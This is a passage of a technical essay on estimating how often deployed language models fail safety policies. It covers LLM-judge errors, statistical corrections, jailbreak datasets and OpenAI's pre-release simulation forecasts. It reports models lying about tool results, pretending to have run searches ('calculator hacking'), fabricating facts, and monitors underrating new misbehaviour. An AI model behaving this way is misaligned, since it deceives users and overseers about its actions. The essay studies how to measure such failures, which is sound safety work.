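| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The judge with the highest precision, Qwen2.5-7B, found 8% where the truth was 45%. The three general-purpose models are small and old, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current judge should do better. The arithmetic applies to any judge, though. Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest multiplying the flagged share by the precision, which removes false alarms. For HarmBench's classifier this works well (53% × 0.835 ≈ 44%). For Qwen2.5-7B it lowers an estimate that was already far too low, as Gao points out. The full correction is

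$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

and measuring recall takes labels on records that the judge did not flag.

Newer judges also miss many successful jailbreaks in some areas. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators and compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The verdicts matched the labels on 89.0% of the responses, but the evaluators missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. The researchers then reviewed every disagreement. This is a reasonable way to find labeling mistakes, but it can only raise the agreement, because nobody rereads the responses that the human and the evaluators mislabeled in the same way.

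Shared mistakes are especially misleading when an estimator learned from the judge that later grades it. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) tunes a lightweight estimate of prevalence on a language model's labels and checks it against labels from the same model. The paper acknowledges that this comparison can't detect errors in the labels because they affect both sides equally. If the judge always passes bad medical advice, an estimator trained on its verdicts will too, and the measured error will be zero.

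### Judges that agree on 99% of responses

Two judges can agree on almost every response and still disagree about which ones are unsafe. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge 2,691 responses from GPT-5.4-mini. One judge labeled 5 responses unsafe and the other labeled 19, but only one response was labeled unsafe by both.

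| | Judge B: unsafe | Judge B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: unsafe | 1 | 4 |
| Judge A: safe | 18 | 2,668 |

They agree on 2,669 of the 2,691 responses, or 99.2%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Judges who handed out 5 and 19 "unsafe" verdicts at random would agree 99.1% of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9918 - 0.9911}{1 - 0.9911} \approx 0.08$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A program that answered "safe" every time would agree with judge A on 99.8% of the responses and with judge B on 99.3%. It would match each judge better than they match each other.

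The unsafe rate is 0.19% according to judge A and 0.71% according to judge B. An estimate of 0.45% would be too high by judge A's labels and too low by judge B's. Reading the 23 responses that at least one judge flagged would settle which flags are right, but not which unsafe responses both judges missed.

Zhou and colleagues also had two people label a random sample of 185 responses from four models. The two people agreed on 182 of the 183 responses that both rated as clearly safe or unsafe. The judges did worse, flagging 20 and 21 of the 185 responses as unsafe when the published agreement figures imply that 15 were. But only about 50 of the responses came from GPT-5.4-mini, and at an unsafe rate of 0.2 to 0.7%, a sample that small would usually contain no unsafe responses. The audit therefore can't show which judge was closer to the truth for that model.

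Even a very small rate of false alarms matters when failures are rare. Dobi and colleagues give the relation between the true rate θ and the measured rate, where r is the share of unsafe items that the labeler catches and f is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags:

$$\text{measured rate} = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

If θ and f are both 0.1%, about half of the items labeled unsafe are actually safe. The formula also applies to human labelers. If the true rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who wrongly marks one safe conversation in a thousand as unsafe would measure a rate of nearly 0.2%. In a random sample, people should therefore read every record marked unsafe a second time, which takes little work because there are few of them.

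### Correcting an estimate with a small labeled sample

Labels can also repair an estimate. Prediction-powered inference combines a model's predictions on all records with human labels on a few. Let N be the number of records, n the number that people label, ŷ the judge's verdict (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and y the human label. Then

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\,(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

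The first term is the judge's estimate for all traffic, and the second is its average error on the labeled sample. Suppose the judge flags 1.0% of all records. People label a random 2,000 and find that the judge missed 16 unsafe records and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones.

- The mean gap is (16 − 4) / 2,000 = +0.6 percentage points.
- The corrected rate is 1.0% + 0.6 = 1.6%.
- The gap for a single record is 1, 0 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.10.
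- The standard error is 0.10 / √2,000 = 0.22 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 2.0%.

The 0.6-point gap is also the estimation error that a retrospective test is meant to find, and here it means the system looked safer than it was.

If the team had ignored the judge and used only the 2,000 labels, the interval would have been about 1.1% to 2.2%. The judge's verdicts therefore narrowed the interval about as much as 1,200 extra labels would have. This is useful, but the human labels still contributed more than the judge did. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests including a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4. In this example it is 0.39.

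Without the correction, the judge's verdicts on 100,000 records would give an interval of 0.94% to 1.06%, which excludes the correct 1.6%. More records would narrow it further. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, found that intervals that treated the predictions as correct missed the true value in all of its real applications. Arawjo warns that a judge's high agreement with people is no reason to skip the correction. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

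The correction can fail when unsafe records are very rare. Suppose a judge correctly flags 0.02% of records and misses another 0.05%. A random sample of 2,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of the missed records. If the labels and verdicts match on every sampled record, the formula returns 0.02% with an interval of zero width, although the true rate is 0.07%. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports a similar failure for a related method that chooses which records to label. On one dataset with rare events, its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, but for unsafe rates below 1% the practical minimum is in the thousands.

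A corrected estimate is no longer label-free, because it needs new labels every month. A team that reuses last month's correction assumes that the judge's errors haven't changed. For HarmBench's classifier in the data from Wan and colleagues, the correction learned on Llama-2 is −0.2 percentage points. Applied to Llama-3, it would change the classifier's estimate from 1.9% to 1.7%, while the human labels give 5.0%.

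### Conversations missing from the records

The sample can represent only the conversations the operator kept. Customers with a zero-retention contract leave no records, and other users may delete theirs. People who take care to leave no record may well use the system differently from everyone else. Suppose the stored 90% of the traffic has an unsafe rate of 0.2% and the missing 10% has a rate of 1%. The overall rate is then 0.28%, but labeling more stored records would not reveal it.

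A guardrail also creates gaps in the labels, because the model never responds to a blocked prompt. Labelers can judge whether the block was right, but not whether the model would have refused anyway. This matters if the operator wants to estimate what would happen with a more lenient guardrail.

Technical failures can leave out the records that the test needs. Dobi and colleagues found that some new posts had no risk score when the sampling ran, so they gave these posts a typical score to keep them eligible for selection. An operator who skipped unscored records would lose some of the newest content.

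### Policy changes between the event and the label

If people label a March conversation in June, the policy may have changed in between. Pinterest labels each post under the policy in effect on the day people saw it. This is the right choice for testing an estimate, because the estimate was about that policy.

Suppose an operator estimates an unsafe rate of 1.0% for March. Labels under the March policy give 1.2%, and labels under a stricter June policy give 3.0%. The estimator's error is 0.2 points under the March policy, but a team that used the June policy would find an error of 2.0 points and might discard a good estimator. Policy revisions can change many labels, as when Xiaohongshu's revision changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts.

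The operator still needs to know the 3.0% figure, since it is a better guide to July. The simplest solution is to have people label each sampled record under both policies. This takes less than twice the work, since they read each conversation only once.

Relabeling old records with a newer judge model can also change the unsafe rate, even though the conversations and the policy are the same. The Pinterest system, for example, started with models of GPT-4's generation and has since moved to newer ones. Zhou and colleagues could not record exactly which versions of Gemini and DeepSeek they tested, because neither provider reported them.

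### How *JailbreaksOverTime* got its labels

*JailbreaksOverTime*, a collection of dated jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023, is the closest public example of records that researchers labeled afterward. Piet and colleagues labeled its prompts in three ways.

| Part of the collection | How the label was made |
|---|---|
| 3,000 jailbreaks | Simulated from 76 jailbreak texts on an archived website, ten per day, with popular and fast-rising texts more likely |
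| About 900 jailbreaks | Collected from online forums and similar sites and confirmed by hand |
| 19,650 harmless prompts | Real conversations, read by a person only if a moderation tool flagged a model's response |

The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks needed no individual labels because each came from a list of known jailbreaks. For the same reason, no user is known to have sent them on those dates. Most of the jailbreak texts did not include a harmful request, so the researchers added one from other datasets. The 3,000 prompts use only 76 different texts, so they provide far less independent evidence than 3,000 different texts would.

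The forum jailbreaks have the best labels. The researchers started with 3,219 prompts that another dataset had marked as jailbreaks and found that many did not fit their own definition. They kept only general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, and removed those written for a single purpose. A guardrail's score on this test therefore doesn't show whether it catches single-purpose jailbreaks.

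The harmless prompts have the same problem as flagged-only labeling. Piet and colleagues generated a response to each real prompt with an open model and ran OpenAI's moderation service on the responses. They read only the roughly 1,200 prompts whose responses it flagged, and found 54 hidden jailbreaks. The other 18,500 kept the label "harmless", so a jailbreak among them would be mislabeled if the model refused it or the moderation service missed the harmful response.

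Tests by Wan and colleagues, in which the moderation service caught only 13 of 48 unsafe responses, give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the service also caught about 27% here, roughly 145 jailbreaks would remain among the harmless prompts. The prompts and models were different, so the real number could be much lower. But Piet and colleagues report results at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is about 20 of the 19,650 prompts. A detector that correctly flagged 145 mislabeled jailbreaks would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

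Despite these problems, the collection is useful for testing an estimator of a guardrail's miss rate. A tester could give the estimator the first month's labels, hide the rest, and check whether its estimates rise along with the first-month detector's miss rate. An estimate that assumed a constant miss rate would be off by about 5 points at the end.

### Delay

If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, labeling 7,700 records takes about 640 hours, or four weeks for a team of four. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling with a language model was about 15 times faster than using only human reviewers and cost less than a tenth as much. They first checked the model's labels against majority votes of three people, and they keep checking samples of its labels.

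Shorter delays help only if the labels still describe the current system. In one experiment, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, which worked as well as weekly retraining on human labels. An operator who did the same would replace the detector four times during a four-week labeling project, so the labels would give the correct estimation error for a detector no longer in use.

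An operator who keeps the labels from monthly tests will have twelve labeled datasets with real shifts after a year, which amounts to a private version of the missing suite. Developers can then test new estimators on these records, as long as they tune them on the earlier months and hold out the latest ones for the test.

The ranking argument for exchangeable shifts also applies to these monthly errors, but a limit that holds with 95% probability requires at least 19 of them, which take more than a year and a half to collect. The operator will probably have replaced the model by then, and neighboring months are too similar to count as independent shifts. Testing several countries or products in the same month is faster, but each needs its own labeled sample.

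## Can forecasts recorded before a release test an estimator?

A forecast recorded before a release can test an estimator on traffic that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can adjust the forecast to fit the results. Labeling stored conversations tests the estimator only on past traffic. For the forecast to work as a test, the record has to specify the estimator, the threshold for counting a response as unsafe, the list of categories and the rule for scoring the forecast.

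The most detailed public attempt is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

### Replaying old conversations with the new model

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut each conversation off after that message.
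2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Freeze the grading instructions and have automated graders score the replies. The share flagged in each category is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

No person labels the new traffic, so the forecast is a label-free estimate that relies on a judge. Eleven of the 20 categories covered disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine covered misaligned behavior, such as lying about the results of a tool. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The data excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users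 who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

The abstract describes blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4 and retrospective analyses of three earlier releases. The comparison of forecast and observed rates covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gives 60 pairs.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests to the model than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the work, gives a figure of 5.1% for replayed conversations.

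### What OpenAI recorded, and when

The primary results for GPT-5.4 use forecasts made after its release, although the announcement calls the predictions pre-registered. According to the paper's appendix, Williams and colleagues filed forecasts and scoring rules with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on March 6, 2026. They then improved their simulation and filed the revised forecasts used in the primary results on April 20, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21, so the revised forecasts were still blinded.

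They planned to compare the forecasts with two baselines. The "unchanged" estimate is each category's rate for the previous model. The other baseline uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For each category, a line fitted to three earlier models converts the failure rate on these prompts into a rate for ordinary traffic.

The scoring rule was the binomial negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a category the rate p, and the graders flag K of N real replies, its score is

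$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Lower scores are better, and in the long run forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score. The table shows one-sided p-values, the chance of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better than the baseline.

| Version of the forecasts | Against the "unchanged" estimate | Against the challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
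| March 6, original | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, revised, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either baseline. The final version was not significantly better than the "unchanged" estimate. Its comparison with the challenging-prompts baseline gave a p-value of 0.047, which Williams and colleagues write should not count as confirmation.

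One typing error accounts for almost all of the change from 0.20 to 0.66. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was 74 per 100,000 replies, but the correct rate was 267.7. The error made the "unchanged" estimate look much worse than it was. Without a public record, outsiders could not see how much the conclusion depended on this entry.

### How close the forecasts came

The table shows six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

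| Category | "Unchanged" (rate for GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, lying about tools, which became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

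OpenAI's announcement gives a median error of 1.5×, so a true rate of 10 typically got a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5× for both the simulation and the "unchanged" estimate. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 pairs. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the "unchanged" estimate. Both correlations are high mainly because some categories are always far more common than others.

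Of the 11 forecasts for disallowed content, 8 were too low, 2 were too high, and 1 matched the published figure to the last decimal place. So most of the errors made GPT-5.4 look safer than it turned out to be.

The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the challenging prompts did. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging-prompt baseline. Three of the baseline's six misses were in extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no failures in any of the models, so the baseline could not predict a change. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 study, in which the simulation was right in all 4 and the baseline in 2. The other 9 come from the retrospective analyses, although a forum post with the same title as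 the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study.

The simulation also came closer than the "unchanged" estimate in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. The categories are grouped by outcome, so an operator can't know before the release which group a category will fall into. By definition, the "unchanged" estimate is wrong by at least 1.5× in the large-change group.

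### How much the users changed

The forecast used people's conversations with GPT-5.2, which was meant to be the main difference between its data and the outcome data. To measure the effect of this difference, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies to old conversations with both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the same simulated environment. With a perfect simulation of ChatGPT, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The larger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. The two kinds of error can partly cancel, so an accurate overall forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

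The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31 and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on March 12, so users had only weeks to change their habits, and the product was still ChatGPT. The study therefore tests an estimator mainly on a change of model. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about releases that give a model very different abilities or tools. The study provides even less evidence about a launch in a new country.

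Misbehavior rates also varied from week to week under the same model, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was updating its instructions to the models during this time, which could explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations may work better than the longer periods they chose.

### The same grader on both sides

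GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If it makes the same mistakes on both, the forecast rate can match the measured rate exactly even though both are wrong. The same problem can arise when an estimator learns from the judge that later grades it.

A grader's false alarms can hide a bad forecast. In the invented example below, the true rate of unsafe replies is five times as high after release as in the simulation. The grader catches half of the unsafe replies and wrongly flags 20 safe ones per 100,000.

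| Per 100,000 replies | Simulation | After release | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 2 | 10 | 5× |
| Flagged correctly | 1 | 5 | 5× |
| All flagged | 21 | 25 | 1.2× |

The forecast predicts what this grader will report after the release. That is useful for spotting changes, but it is not the unsafe rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are the outputs of fixed procedures that may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model.

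The errors appear to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted a rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models compared. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

The GPT-5.5 card also reports a check against human labels for a different monitor, which looks for misbehavior by coding agents. The monitor caught 97.6% of cases on 21 transcripts that OpenAI had rated as severe, but only 69% on 63 borderline ones. When OpenAI removed a category of misbehavior from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the severe cases in that category as severe. So a grader can do well on known problems and still underrate a new one. The same grader would underrate it again after the release.

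Finding these errors requires people to label random samples of both the simulated and the real replies, using the sample sizes and error corrections described in the previous section.

### One release is one test

Forecasts for twenty categories provide fewer than twenty independent tests because the categories share the same model, users, simulation and graders. If the simulation handles web searches badly, the forecasts for all categories that involve searching will be off.

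The paper's significance test treats each category as a separate unit. For the nine categories with a challenging-prompts baseline, it covers every combination of keeping or reversing the winner in each, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. In 24 of these, the simulation's average advantage is at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 24/512 = 0.047. If each release counted as one unit instead, three releases would give 8 combinations, and the smallest possible p-value would be 1/8 = 0.125. Getting below 0.05 would take at least five releases, even if the simulation won in every one.

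Only one of the three releases had blinded forecasts. By the earlier calculation for independent shifts, the 95% confidence upper bound on the chance of failure at the next release is 95% after one success.

More releases will help only if OpenAI scores its forecasts. In April 2026, it published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in that model's system card and described the method as still experimental. In July, it wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that a fair check of these forecasts was not feasible because the simulation had changed too much since April. OpenAI had forecast 56 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, but it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average, so most of the difference in harassment probably comes from how it measured harassment.

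A useful record therefore has to include the graders and the simulation code, in a form that will still run months later. If the team improves the simulation, it can keep running the old version alongside the new one until it has scored the old forecasts.

### Simulating tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chats because their behavior depends on files, websites and other programs. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, many of which change something. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the harm that the forecast is supposed to prevent.

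OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart.

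This is a big improvement, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge. A comparison of single sessions is also unlikely to reveal a difference that affects one session in 10,000, and severe failures would be about that rare. A stronger check is that GPT-5.4's simulated misbehavior rates roughly matched its real ones in these sessions. Williams and colleagues also forecast GPT-5.5's rates for internal coding, but report no outcomes to compare them with.

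OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum Group, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many severe flags for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This forecast also needs the same check against real use.

### Failures too rare to replay

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. OpenAI's announcement gives a practical limit of about one in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehavior, the limit in the GPT-5.4 study was about one in 35,000, assuming the automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1.

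Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Instead of recording whether a query produced a harmful response, they estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will be harmful. A query that got ten safe responses may still have an elicitation probability of 1%. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

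$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. In this invented example, k is such that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds.

| One query in | −ln Q | Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% | Extrapolated |

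A test of 1,000 queries would typically find none that succeeds more than 1% of the time, but a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that succeeds about one time in eight.

To check the extrapolation, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the curve on 100 to 1,000 queries, predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and then measured it. With 900 queries for fitting and 90,000 for checking, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the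 extrapolation.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses and checked whether they contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. A keyword check can count a refusal as a success if it mentions the word. The same check scored both the forecast and the outcome, so this test also has a shared grader.

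The study drew its fitting and checking queries from the same source, so it tests a change in scale but not a distribution shift. Jones and colleagues state this limit and note that attackers may adapt to the model. The held-out sets were also at most about a thousand times larger than the sets used for fitting, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of queries.

### What outsiders can repeat

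Outsiders can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with OpenAI's real rates. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where chance would be 50%.

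The forecasts were much less accurate for behavior that involves tools. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) classed six of the categories as related to agents, and errors on these were about 37 times larger than on the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, with little that resembles agents at work. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, but this mattered less. Without it, the average error on misaligned behavior rose from 3.6× to 4.0×.

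Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. The ranking agreed closely with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, for the 11 models that appeared in both (a rank correlation of 0.97). But the judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll note that it may favor other OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so this doesn't rule out the bias.

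Only OpenAI can measure failure rates in real ChatGPT use, so outsiders can't check a forecast of those rates themselves. They can register a WildChat forecast for the next model and compare it with whatever OpenAI publishes, but they would have to trust OpenAI's sampling and graders. They can avoid this by forecasting results on their own test. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 forecasts about models that its researchers expected companies to release within months, each with a result that would refute it. One group of forecasts predicts that newer models will keep getting worse at holding back advice when a user needs empathy. The researchers recorded these in their own paper, which they acknowledge is weaker than registering them with a third party. Such forecasts also concern test scores, not failure rates in real traffic.

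A company that runs its own chatbot on a commercial model is in a better position, because it has both the old and new conversations. Before switching to a new version of the model, it can replay last month's conversations and record forecasts from the simulation, any other estimator it wants to test, and the "unchanged" estimate. After the switch, it can have people label a random sample of the real replies, then compute the signed error of each forecast.
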